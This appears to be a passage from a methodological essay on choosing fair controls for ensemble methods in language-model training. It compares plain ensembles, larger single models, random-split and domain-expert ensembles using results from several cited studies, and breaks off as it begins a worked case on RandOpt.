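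Even "parameters" can mean either a model's total or only those used for each token. One of the changes Sengupta tested gives a model many small expert networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It brought the largest average gain, but the models with this change had about 161 million parameters in total, compared with 51 million for the plain model. The number of parameters active on each token was nearly the same, so the comparison matched compute but not capacity. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that no single measure is sufficient, since two models can swap ranks when they are compared by operations instead of parameters. A fair report of an ensemble comparison gives the training compute, the running compute and the total number of parameters on each side.

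### Data, tuning and selection

Models trained with equal compute can still see different amounts of distinct data. The model trained longer could read 80B different tokens or the same 20B four times. If all four ensemble members read the same 20B, a control with 80B different tokens has four times as much distinct data to learn from. But too much repetition can hurt the control. When Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, extra passes first lowered the loss and then raised it. A lab with plenty of text should give the control new data, and a lab with little text should repeat the data and retune the settings. Sengupta removed one source of doubt by giving all configurations with the same seed identical batches of text.

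Tuning is harder to match because papers seldom report all of it. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3B model on mathematical text. The model averaged 30.59% on three mathematics tests with the reference settings and 35.82% with better settings. An ensemble of eight models with the better settings scored 40.58%. Comparing the ensemble with the single model at the reference settings would show a gain of 10 points, but just over half of that gain came from tuning the single model.

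The old training recipe should get as many trial runs as the new one. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on choosing training settings on a limited budget, compared a planned search of 16 runs with 16 randomly chosen runs. In three of five attempts, the random runs found settings at least as good. The planned search may have other advantages, but its best result is not evidence that planning helped.

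*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested a method that evolves sets of system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives. The method generates 640 candidate prompts and the simple baseline generates ten, so the paper matched the search effort by also running the baseline with 640. Keeping the ten prompts that differed most in wording barely improved the baseline. Selecting from the same 640 with the new method's rule produced the highest share of responses that were both good and novel, beating even the full method, although the full method still led on a combined quality score. A comparison with the ten-prompt baseline alone could not have separated the effect of the selection rule from that of the evolution.

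The comparison should also control for selection. If a lab trains 20 new models and keeps the five that do best on validation data, it should choose the old ensemble from 20 models as well. Random selection is another option, but one draw is not enough. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared carefully chosen sets of reward functions with one set of five drawn at random from a pool of 50. The random set happened to include a function that ruins training by itself, and it scored 0.047, compared with about 0.79 for the chosen sets. This shows that a bad component can do great damage, but it is little evidence of how a typical random set would perform.

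The final comparison should also use data that wasn't used to make these choices. Sengupta tuned and compared models on the same validation text, and so calls the findings development results. Kim and colleagues chose their pre-training recipes by validation loss and did not look at the benchmarks until the end.

### The combining rule

The rule for combining models can determine whether an ensemble beats an ordinary model. In one test by Li and colleagues, averaging the parameters of their largest domain experts equally gave a perplexity of 18.0, worse than an ordinary model's 14.2, while weighting the experts by relevance to the text gave a better 13.4. If the new method uses a weighted rule, the control needs one too, with its weights chosen the same way.

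Choosing what to hold equal is harder when another model combines the answers. Kim found that the gain from a second candidate answer depended on the control, and later repeated the comparison with three candidates on 200 questions. With weaker candidates, the final model was right 41.5% of the time when it read three different answers, 38.8% when it read one answer three times and 45.2% when it read one answer once. With stronger candidates, it was right 62.0% of the time with three different answers, 58.7% with one answer repeated and 55.3% with one answer read once. Repeating an answer was the harder baseline to beat only with stronger candidates, so it is safest to run both baselines, which needs no new training.

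### Which control to run first

What to hold equal depends on what the lab will deploy. If it will deploy one model, it should compare single models trained with the old and new recipes, averaging the results over several seeds. If the new recipe takes more training compute, the lab should also compare it with the old recipe trained longer to match. If the deployed model comes from merging or distilling several new models, the lab should merge or distil the same number of old ones in the same way.

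If the lab will deploy K models, the first control is K models trained with the old recipe from different seeds and combined by the same rule, because no other control isolates the effect of the recipe. The second is one larger model that uses the same inference compute as the ensemble, since that is the main alternative use of the compute. Before training either control, the lab can sample its old model repeatedly until it has used the same amount of inference compute. If the new ensemble is no more accurate than this baseline, its accuracy doesn't justify deploying it, and the lab can skip training the other controls.

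If the claim is that specialisation helps, the first control should be a random-split ensemble, because it keeps the amount of data per member equal. The second should be an ensemble of K models, each trained on all the data with a different seed. This takes more compute to train when the specialists share one pass through the data, but it shows whether the lab should have divided the data at all.

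A lab that has not decided what to deploy should train the old recipe with K seeds to get all four scores in the two-by-two design. If five old models are too expensive, it can compare two old models with two new ones. By the correlation formula for averaged predictions, combining two models has about five-eighths of the effect of combining five. Comparing five new models with two old ones would repeat the original error on a smaller scale.

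## How strong a plain ensemble is against one larger model

In the second lab's test, an ensemble of five models trained with the old recipe scored 66, and an ensemble of five trained with the new recipe scored 68. Suppose one larger model, trained with the old recipe, costs as much to run as five of these models and scores 70. The lab should then deploy the larger model, even though the new recipe makes better ensembles. In other cases, the new ensemble can beat the larger model but lose to the old ensemble. Either baseline can change the decision, so a lab that runs only one may make the wrong choice.

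Which of the two is harder to beat depends mainly on how much a larger model can still gain from the available data.

### Early results with images

Researchers used to save ensembles for the end of a project, to get a small final gain from their largest network. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) tried replacing the large network with an ensemble of smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, eight width-2 networks matched the 95% accuracy of one width-8 network, using about half the computation.

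Kondratyuk and colleagues tested EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from b0, the smallest, upwards, on ImageNet. An ensemble of two b3 networks was more accurate than one b4 and took less computation, but ensembles of b0 networks gave less accuracy for their computation than a single b1. Kondratyuk and colleagues suggest that large networks begin to overfit the dataset, which leaves more room for an ensemble to improve on them. To make overfitting easier to see, they left out the special image alterations used to train the original EfficientNets, which probably made the larger networks easier to beat.

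Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a suitably chosen single network can perform as well as an ensemble on unfamiliar data, where ensembles also had a reputation for doing better. A single network's accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicted its accuracy on images from a different source, and ensembles followed the same trend. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble didn't help.

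Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains. A lab claiming that a new method makes ensembles more robust therefore needs to compare them with a single model that is equally accurate on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one large network that does as well isn't always easy.

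### Scarce text, ample compute

Kim and colleagues studied language model training when a developer has far more compute than text. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A common rule for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, which would give a model of only 10 million parameters for that much text.

With the usual settings, extra parameters eventually increased the loss, just as extra passes did, and the best single model reached 3.75. With much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual value, larger models kept improving. Their losses fit the formula

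loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term is the part of the loss that a larger model can remove. Because the exponent is close to 1, making a model ten times as large removes about nine-tenths of it. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 3.47, so even an infinitely large model would improve on that by only 0.04.

The alternative was a plain ensemble of K models. Kim and colleagues averaged the members' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This gives a slightly different result from averaging the probabilities. For example, if there are two possible answers and two members give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging the logits gives it a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.60.

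In this comparison, an ensemble of K models with N parameters each counts as having NK parameters, so eight 300-million-parameter models are compared with one 2.4-billion-parameter model. The ensemble reached a loss of 3.32, while the formula gives 3.45 for the single model.

Three ensemble members, rather than eight, are enough to beat a loss of 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. One model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. As members with the same settings joined it, the loss approached 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly as 1/K for K members, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. Three members should therefore get two-thirds of the possible gain of 0.23, which gives a loss of about 3.42, and the measured ensemble of three did beat the single-model limit.

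| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Parameters of one model, with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Number of 300M models, with the best settings for one model | 3.34 |
| Number of 300M models, with better settings for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

Member size matters too. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had an estimated limit above 3.43, so no number of these models would beat a large enough single model.

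The paper's best-known figure, a 5.17-fold saving in data, comes from the last row of the table. Kim and colleagues also trained single models with the usual weight decay on up to 1.6 billion tokens. From those results they estimated that, to reach a loss of 3.17, the standard recipe would need just over a billion tokens, 5.17 times the 200 million they started with.

Ensembling accounts for only part of that saving. A single model with strong weight decay and unlimited parameters would save a factor of 2.29, so ensembling would contribute a further factor of about 2.3. These limits are also extrapolations. The value of 3.17 comes from a curve through four points, each itself the estimated limit of another curve. Among the models that were actually trained, the best single model saved a factor of 2.09 and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models saved a factor of 3.75, so ensembling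 contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The advantage over single models is better supported. Repeating the single-model runs with three seeds moved their estimated limit by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. With this little training text, a new method that beats one huge model may still do worse than an ensemble of three ordinary small models.

### A new method against eight plain models

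In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used a plain ensemble as the main baseline in a similar situation, with 100 million tokens of text and a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained eight models independently for 32 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the data), 256 epochs in total, and averaged the models' probabilities with equal weights. Training 16 models for 16 epochs each did worse.

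The new method, q0, produces many models from one or two training runs. Every two epochs it saves a copy of the model, then raises the learning rate again so that the next copy will be different. After a warm-up period, each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before. At the end, q0 uses held-out text to choose which copies to combine and how much weight to give each.

q0 matched the baseline's loss after about 56 epochs when it could combine any number of copies, and after about 67 when it could combine only eight. These are the reported savings of 4.6 times (256/56) and 3.8 times (256/67). The figures differ because extra members reduce the loss further. After 56 epochs q0 has 28 copies, so it can use up to 28 members against the baseline's eight. The figure of 3.8 is the fairer one for judging the training method.

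Even 3.8 partly reflects how the ensemble members are selected and weighted, rather than the method alone. After 67 epochs, q0 selects its eight members from about 33 copies and weights them unequally, while the baseline uses all eight of its models with equal weight. Selecting among copies that take little compute to produce is arguably part of the method, but the lab could at least fit the baseline's ensemble weights on the same held-out text, which would need no new training.

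Counting epochs also leaves out some of q0's computation. Unless the previous copy's predictions are stored in advance, that copy has to process the training text too, which by the usual approximations adds about a third to the compute per epoch. In the worst case, q0 would reduce training compute by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 3.8.

When q0 and the baseline each used 256 epochs, q0 reached a loss of 3.003 and the baseline 3.048, but q0 was combining 128 models. q0 also scored 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points higher on three benchmarks, but each score had a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points. The lower loss is therefore better evidence for q0 than the benchmark scores are.

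### Plentiful text

A larger model usually beats a plain ensemble when there is enough text for the larger model to keep learning. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares single models with ensembles of two or three in several model families, matching either total parameters or training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model.

One set of comparisons used small models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, all trained on the same 8.5 billion bytes.

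| Parameters per member | One member | Three members combined | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.859 (21.4 million) |
| 50.7 million | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.764 (170.3 million) |

In the first row, combining three models reduces the loss by 0.024, while using one larger model reduces it by 0.083. In the second row, the reductions are 0.018 and 0.049. The ensemble's gain is therefore 29% of the larger model's in the first row and 36% in the second. The larger models have about a tenth more parameters than the three members combined, which is too small a difference to explain the gap.

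The paper explains this trend with two power laws. As models grow, the gain from combining them shrinks, but the gain from making them even larger shrinks faster. In DataDecide, a public family of language models, a tenfold increase in model size would leave about 69% of the gain from combining models but only 56% of the gain from a given further increase in size. If both laws continue to hold, ensembles will eventually outperform a single larger model.

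The model size at which a pair would overtake one larger model is very uncertain. For DataDecide models with matched training compute, the paper's estimate is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For Pythia, another public family, with matched parameters and data, it is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about how much loss no model can remove, and the DataDecide estimate is extrapolated from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

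The winner can also depend on whether the models are matched on parameters or on compute. A pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each beat one model with 759 million parameters and the same training data, with a loss of 0.5594 against 0.5650. But the pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on about a quarter more data, which used the same training compute as the pair and needs about a fifth less compute to run. The comparison used existing checkpoints at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, so models trained specifically for it might rank differently.

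Ensembles did better on specialised text, such as chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs. Their members disagreed more on this text, and many ensembles beat single models under both kinds of matching. This doesn't necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles have no special robustness, because they compared systems with equal performance on ordinary data, whereas the systems here have equal budgets. Their image tests also kept the same classes, while a chess game has little in common with ordinary web text.

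The same paper warns against saving compute on the plain ensemble by training one model partway, then continuing from it several times with different data orders. If the models share the first half of their training, the ensemble loses about 63% of the gain it would have had from fully independent members, so a control built this way would be much too easy to beat.

### Counting in plain members

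A gain of 0.02 in log loss can be large on one test and trivial on another. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, therefore report a method's deep ensemble equivalent, which is the size of the smallest plain ensemble whose average score is at least as good as the method's. This size can be a fraction because they interpolate linearly between the scores of neighbouring ensemble sizes.

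The score is based on log loss, computed after correcting for over- or underconfidence. The correction divides all of a system's logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on separate data. Without this correction, the ranking of methods can depend on how confident each one is.

Suppose a method combines ten models saved during one training run and has a corrected log loss of 0.715. The lab also measures plain ensembles of several sizes. (All these numbers are invented.)

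| Plain members | Corrected log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.692 |

The method's loss is halfway between those of plain ensembles of three and four models, so its deep ensemble equivalent is 3.5. Its loss is 0.085 lower than that of one ordinary model, but it uses ten models, and a plain ensemble of ten would do better. The method could still be useful if training is the main expense. If the whole training run takes as much compute as training two ordinary models, the lab gets the performance of 3.5 but has to run ten models every time it uses the system.

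Real methods show the same trade-off. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 plain networks for each architecture on the CIFAR tests and 50 on ImageNet. Many popular methods needed dozens of predictions to match a handful of these networks. On the CIFAR tests, methods that save several models from one run needed two to five times fewer training epochs than plain ensembles of equal quality, but they could take up to 25 times as much compute to run.

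In one case, an ensemble of about 70 saved models did as well as an ensemble of 100 plain ones. Ashukha and colleagues took this as a sign that the plain networks needed longer training or a different learning-rate schedule. When a method matches an unusually large number of plain models, the control may be weak.

They also found a baseline that needs no additional training and that many papers omit. On ImageNet, averaging one network's predictions over several random crops of each image came close to a plain ensemble with the same number of predictions.

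A larger model's gain can also be measured in plain ensemble members. In the experiments with 200 million tokens, the best possible single model was worth fewer than three plain members with 300 million parameters each. For the small byte-level models, however, the correlation formula predicts that no plain ensemble of 6.5-million-parameter members could match the single 21.4-million-parameter model, which reached a loss of 0.859. Even an unlimited number of members would only reach about 0.905.

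### Which baseline is harder

A plain ensemble is likely to be harder to beat than one larger model when data is scarce and compute is ample. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on less than one distinct token per parameter, and a larger model soon had nothing more to learn from that data. When the members are small and have plenty of data, the larger model is likely to be harder to beat. The DataDecide pair had about 79 tokens per parameter and only tied with a single model that used the same training compute.

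A lab can check this for itself with three training runs: two seeds of the old recipe and one model twice as large. If the two seeds' averaged predictions have a lower loss than the larger model, the plain ensemble is the harder baseline for a method that uses two models. For a method that uses five, the ensemble's gain will be about 1.6 times as large, but the comparison is then with a model five times as large.

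The lab has to tune the larger model properly. With the usual weight decay, Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter model, but it did better once they had tuned both models. The lab should also run the check on the kind of data it cares about, since an ensemble that does worse than the larger model on web text may do better on chess.

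## Domain experts against randomly split experts

Suppose a lab sorts its text by domain into five equal parts and trains one specialist on each. An ensemble of five models that differ only in their random seed, each trained on all the text, could outperform the specialists just because its members trained for longer. A random-split ensemble, whose members are each trained on a random fifth of the text, removes this difference. If the specialists outperform it, the lab can attribute the gain to sorting by domain.

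Li and colleagues compared Branch-Train-Merge's domain experts with an ensemble of experts trained on random splits of the data. The domain experts won easily, but the random-split ensemble did worse than a single ordinary model, so the result is weak evidence of how a good plain ensemble would have done.

### How Branch-Train-Merge works

Branch-Train-Merge first trains one language model on a mixture of eight domains: newswire, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and product reviews. Halfway through the training budget, Li and colleagues make eight copies of the model. Each copy then continues training separately on one domain and becomes that domain's expert.

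To predict the next word of a text, the method takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Each expert's weight is the estimated probability that the text comes from that expert's domain. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the expert's starting weight times the probability it gave to the text so far. Suppose there are two experts, in law and medicine, with equal starting weights, and the law expert gave the text so far nine times the probability that the medical expert did. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. If the law expert gives the next word a probability of 0.5 and the medical expert gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

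The starting weights come from 100 held-out passages of the domain under test. The ordinary model gets no such sample, which slightly favours the experts.

Li and colleagues gave every system the same number of training updates. In the second phase, they divided the processors equally among the eight copies, so each copy trained on an eighth as much text per update as the ordinary model. If the ordinary model trains on 16 units of text, the shared phase uses eight units and the eight experts then use one each, for the same total. But each expert trains on only nine units, eight of them in the shared phase.

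### The result of the random split

For the control, Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on eight random shares of the pooled text. They measured perplexity on 16 domains, eight of which were not in the training data.

| Parameters per model | One ordinary model | Eight random-split members | Eight domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
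| 750 million | 17.0 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 18.9 | 14.6 |

Specialisation clearly matters within this procedure. Splitting randomly instead of by domain raises perplexity by more than four points at every size, even though both ensembles have the same number of members, parameters and updates. Seed noise is far too small to explain this difference. At 125 million parameters, the standard deviation across eight seeds was 0.14 for the ordinary model and 0.05 for the experts.

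Two other experiments support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues removed the relevant expert from the 125-million-parameter ensemble, leaving seven trained on other domains, perplexity on the training domains rose from 17.2 to 26.6, much worse than the ordinary model's 19.9. Li and colleagues also trained experts with no shared phase, so that each was trained on only an eighth as much text as the ordinary model. At 1.3 billion parameters, these experts still reached a perplexity of 15.6, against 16.3 for the ordinary model.

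The trouble starts when the control has to measure the combining effect. At 1.3 billion parameters, the split from the first section gives

16.3 − 14.6 = (18.9 − 14.6) + (16.3 − 18.9) = 4.3 − 2.6

Combining the eight models cannot have caused the 2.6-point drop, because an averaged prediction never has a higher log loss than its members have on average. The random-split members must be worse individually than the ordinary model. The drop therefore includes the harm from dividing the training among eight models, and the method's 4.3-point gain is over an ensemble that nobody would choose to deploy.

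### Why the random ensemble is weak

Li and colleagues suspect that the random-split members make correlated errors. This is plausible, since eight-ninths of each member's training data came from the shared phase. But correlated errors can only shrink the gain from combining the members towards zero, so they cannot explain why the ensemble is worse than the ordinary model.

The members' training probably can. Each member has trained on nine units of text instead of 16. In the second phase, each of its updates also averages over an eighth as much text at the same learning rate, which makes the updates noisier. The domain experts have both disadvantages too, but each one's second-phase text is all of one kind, and at test time the expert trained on that kind of text gets more weight.

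When members are trained on random shares of the data, these weights can't help much, because every member suits every text about equally well. They could even make the ensemble worse. Suppose one of eight members has a log loss 0.01 lower than the others on each of 500 tokens. It has then given the text e⁵ ≈ 148 times the probability that each of the others did, so with equal starting weights it gets a weight of 148/(148 + 7), or 95%. The ensemble becomes almost a single model because of a tiny lead that may be accidental. Controls normally use the same combining rule as the new method, but here it would be fairer to try equal weights as well, which takes no extra training.

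The mixture of domains may also differ. Li and colleagues trained the ordinary model on equal amounts of each domain, and the experts also get equal shares of the compute. But Reddit comments make up about a third of the text in the pool, and newswire about 1%. If the random shares kept these proportions, an ordinary model trained without balancing is the fairer comparison. At 125 million parameters that model scored 23.5, so the imbalance could account for about one of the 2.2 points by which the random ensemble trails. On the eight unfamiliar domains, the random ensemble did slightly better than the unbalanced model at this size (26.0 against 26.4) but worse at the larger sizes.

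The comparison lacks a plain ensemble trained on all the domains with the same total compute as the experts. The results therefore show that domain experts are better than this random ensemble, but not whether they are better than a plain one. The larger experiment by Li and colleagues also lacks this control, because it compared only a set of domain experts with a single model. The 64 experts, trained on 64 domains and with 22.4 billion parameters in total, matched the performance of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had used about 2.4 times as many processor hours.

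Training the members separately also saves time, because the processors exchange less data. At 1.3 billion parameters, updates in the second phase ran 33% faster than the ordinary model's. Members trained on random splits, or members that differ only in their random seed, would also train faster, so the speedup doesn't favor splitting the data by domain.

### Clusters instead of labelled domains

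Branch-Train-Merge requires knowing where each document came from. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge. This method sorts documents into clusters of equal size by their vocabulary, copies an existing language model once per cluster and trains each copy on its own cluster. At test time, an expert's weight depends on how close the text so far is to the centre of that expert's cluster.

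Splitting the training text by cluster can work as well as splitting it by label. On eight collections of text, eight experts trained on clusters reached a perplexity of 8.3, compared with 8.4 for experts trained on the labelled collections and 8.5 for one ordinary model. These gains are small, but training used only 5.2 billion tokens.

Gururangan and colleagues kept the total amount of training text, the training compute and the number of updates equal. They did not match the number of parameters, arguing that it is a misleading measure of the resources training requires. With 16 clusters, their system stores 16 times as many parameters as the ordinary model.

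They then repeated the random-split test by assigning each document to a random cluster. The resulting ensemble was again worse than one ordinary model, and it got worse as the number of clusters grew. They concluded that their improvements "are not the result of ensembling alone".

That conclusion is sound, but the control gets weaker as the number of experts grows, whereas a plain ensemble would get stronger. Mattei and Garreau proved that, under log loss, adding another member trained by the same recipe never hurts on average. In this test, the recipe changes with the number of members. Each member trains on an eighth of the text when there are eight clusters, but only a thirty-second when there are 32. A method with many experts is therefore compared with a weaker control than a method with few.

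### One expert or several

Although neither study included models that differ only in random seed, both scored the single most relevant expert for a text as well as the combined experts. Comparing the two scores partly separates the gain due to specialising from the gain that needs several models. Li and colleagues report results for the eight training domains, and Gururangan and colleagues for general web text after 84 billion tokens of training.

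| Experts | One ordinary model | Most relevant expert | All experts combined | Share of the gain from one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 8 × 125 million | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Li and colleagues, 8 × 1.3 billion | 14.2 | 13.8 | 13.0 | 33% |
| Gururangan and colleagues, 8 × 1.3 billion | 13.82 | 13.64 | 13.24 | 31% |
| Gururangan and colleagues, 32 × 1.3 billion | 13.82 | 13.55 | 13.01 | 33% |

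A relevant expert beats the ordinary model in every row and takes the same compute to run. But with 1.3 billion parameters per expert, about two-thirds of the improvement appears only when several experts answer together. Some of that two-thirds may come from combining different specialties. For instance, a web page about hospital finances falls between two clusters, so two experts could each contribute relevant knowledge. The rest may be the ordinary effect of averaging any two models.

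Most of the extra gain comes from adding the second expert. In the eight-cluster system, perplexity was 13.64 with one expert, 13.27 with two and 13.24 with all eight. The obvious comparison for the two-expert result is an ensemble of two ordinary models trained with different seeds, but that comparison is missing.

The single expert did less well on tasks other than predicting text. Gururangan and colleagues tested a 16-cluster system on six text classification tasks, such as recognising a review's sentiment. The ordinary model averaged 66.2%. The most relevant expert alone averaged 65.4% and beat the ordinary model on only two of the six tasks. Four experts together averaged 68.8%, and all 16 averaged 69.9%. The average gain on these tasks therefore depended entirely on combining experts, which makes the lack of a plain ensemble as a control more serious.

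The comparison with a larger model is stronger. With four of the 16 experts active, the system uses 5.2 billion parameters at a time. It matched the perplexity of an ordinary 6.7-billion-parameter model with about 29% as much training compute, including the compute used to train the starting models. This is good evidence that the system uses compute well, but it doesn't show how much the clusters contribute.

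### Other experts as the baseline

Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), in *HDEE*, assumed that a lab would train domain experts and asked whether all the experts should have the same size and number of training steps. Their baseline has three experts that match on both. One new recipe gives experts in difficult domains more steps and experts in easy domains fewer. The other varies the experts' sizes instead. All three systems have the same number of experts, the same domains, the same combining rule and about the same training compute, so the baseline is a proper ensemble-matched control for this question.

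Ersoy and colleagues report that unequal experts had the lowest perplexity in 20 of 21 domains. This count uses the better of the two new recipes in each domain and includes seven exact ties, which occur because all three systems use the same model as the expert for moderately difficult domains.

Counting the recipes separately gives a clearer result. In the set-up with the greatest inequality, varying the number of steps beat the baseline in 13 domains, lost in one and tied in seven. Varying the model sizes won in eight, lost in six and tied in seven. These models had only 5 to 15 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. In the set-up with models of 90 to 135 million parameters, varying the steps lowered perplexity by at most 0.4 in any domain, and the results table doesn't show how much results varied between seeds.

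The reason for the gains is also uncertain. Perplexity on court cases fell from 67.7 to 64.7 even though the expert covering them had half as many training steps per domain. Each expert trained on three domains in turn, and Ersoy and colleagues suggest that shorter training made this one forget less of its earlier domains. If so, part of the improvement came from reduced forgetting rather than from giving difficult domains more compute. The study did not compare the experts with an ordinary single model or a random-split ensemble, so it cannot show whether domain experts are worth training.

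### One expert for each text

A system that sends each text to a single expert doesn't combine experts' predictions, so there is no combining effect to remove. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They divided a web corpus into 16 clusters, trained one model on the whole corpus, then trained a separate copy of that model on each cluster. The system chooses which copy to use based on the opening of a text or the wording of a question.

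The main question was when to make the copies. If the shared phase uses D tokens and each copy then reads D′ tokens, training uses D + 16D′ tokens in total. A token in the shared phase improves all 16 future experts instead of just one, so splitting becomes worthwhile only when a specialised token lowers its expert's loss more than 16 times as much as a general token would.

The same reasoning helps explain why random splits failed. A random share contains the same mixture as the whole corpus, so a token from it is worth no more than a general token. Splitting can therefore only make the individual models worse, and in the experiments of Li, Gururangan and their colleagues, combining the models did not make up for this. Seto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on pairs of real clusters. As more of the budget went to joint training, the loss fell for the two most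 similar clusters but mostly rose for more distant ones.

They used many smaller training runs to estimate the best time to split. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, they trained one model on 340 billion tokens before the split, then divided the remaining 380 billion among the 16 experts, about 24 billion each. They trained the ordinary model on all 720 billion.

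| Text | One ordinary model | Expert for that domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 11.01 | 9.92 |
| Mathematics exercises | 8.14 | 7.81 |
| Court opinions | 5.76 | 4.85 |
| Program code | 3.74 | 3.42 |
| Medical papers | 7.90 | 7.25 |

Perplexity fell by about 9% on average. On eight question-answering tests, the ordinary model averaged 62.3% and the system of experts 64.3%. An ordinary model with 2.7 billion parameters and the same training compute scored 64.2%, so the experts matched it while needing about half as much compute to run.

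Of the four studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that specialisation itself can help, because only one model answers at a time and both sides use equal compute in training and in use. Storage is still unmatched, since the experts have 20.8 billion parameters in total and the ordinary model has 1.3 billion. The data also differ slightly. The ordinary model read its sample of about 400 billion tokens nearly twice, although Seto and colleagues doubt that the repetition hurt it. The study also doesn't include ordinary models trained from different seeds, so a lab willing to run several models cannot use it to choose between experts and an ordinary ensemble.

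### A design for a new domain recipe

None of the four studies includes an ensemble of models trained on all the data from independent seeds. A lab with a new recipe for training domain experts can add one without multiplying the compute it uses. Suppose the lab plans to train eight experts and to spend half its compute on a shared phase, as Li and colleagues did. Let T be the amount of text used to train one ordinary model, and let one budget be the compute needed to train it.

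| Arm | Text each member reads | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | T from all domains | 1 |
| Eight domain experts | T/2 shared, then T/16 from one domain | 1 |
| Eight random-split members | T/2 shared, then T/16 from a random share | 1 |
| Eight seeds, equal compute | T/8 from all domains | 1 |
| Eight seeds, fully trained | T from all domains | 8 |

The seeds in the last two rows share no training, so their errors should be less correlated than those of the random-split members. But at equal compute, each of the eight is trained on very little text. If text is plentiful, two seeds with T/2 each or four with T/4 may make a stronger ensemble with the same compute. A lab that claims to have found the best use of its training compute should try these too and choose among them on validation data.

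The full set of arms takes 12 compute budgets, but about four are enough for a first answer. The ordinary model, the experts and the random-split members can branch from one shared phase, which reduces their total from three budgets to two. The equal-compute seeds take one more. For the fully trained ensemble, the lab can train a single extra seed and pair it with the ordinary model. By the correlation formula, an ensemble of eight gains about 1.75 times as much as an ensemble of two.

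All arms need the same proportions of each domain, or the domain experts may score better because their training data is better balanced. The lab should score each ensemble with equal weights and with weights that depend on the text, and score each member alone. It should report results on familiar and unfamiliar domains separately because they can differ. When Li and colleagues left out the shared training phase at 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose by 0.3 on the training domains and by 1.5 on the others.

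| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The experts beat the random-split ensemble | A lab that divides its text should divide it by domain |
| The relevant expert alone beats the ordinary model | Specialisation gives a better single model for a known domain |
| The experts beat the ordinary model only when combined | The system is better, but the lab has to run several models |
| The combined experts beat the ordinary model and the best equal-compute seeds | Domain training is a better use of this training budget than ordinary training |
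| The combined experts beat eight fully trained seeds | Domain training makes a better ensemble, even against one with eight times the training compute |

Some combinations of results are easy to misread. Domain experts can beat the random-split ensemble and still lose to the ordinary model, in which case the lab should not have divided its text. They can also beat the equal-compute seeds but lose to the fully trained ones. The domain recipe is then a way to get a good ensemble with less compute, but a lab with enough compute for eight full training runs would do better with its old recipe.

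## A worked case: randomly perturbed models against reinforcement learning

Training models to be domain experts takes sorted data and a separate run for each expert. In *Neural Thickets*, published in March 2026, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of MIT claimed that a lab can find such experts just by adding random noise to a large pretrained model's weights. Their method, RandOpt, mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, but it used 50 answers per question while the reinforcement-learning baselines used one.

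### Guess, check and vote

RandOpt makes 5,000 copies of a finished model and shifts every weight in each copy by a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. Each copy answers the same 200 training questions, but RandOpt doesn't train any of the copies. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring copies and takes a majority vote among them on every new question.

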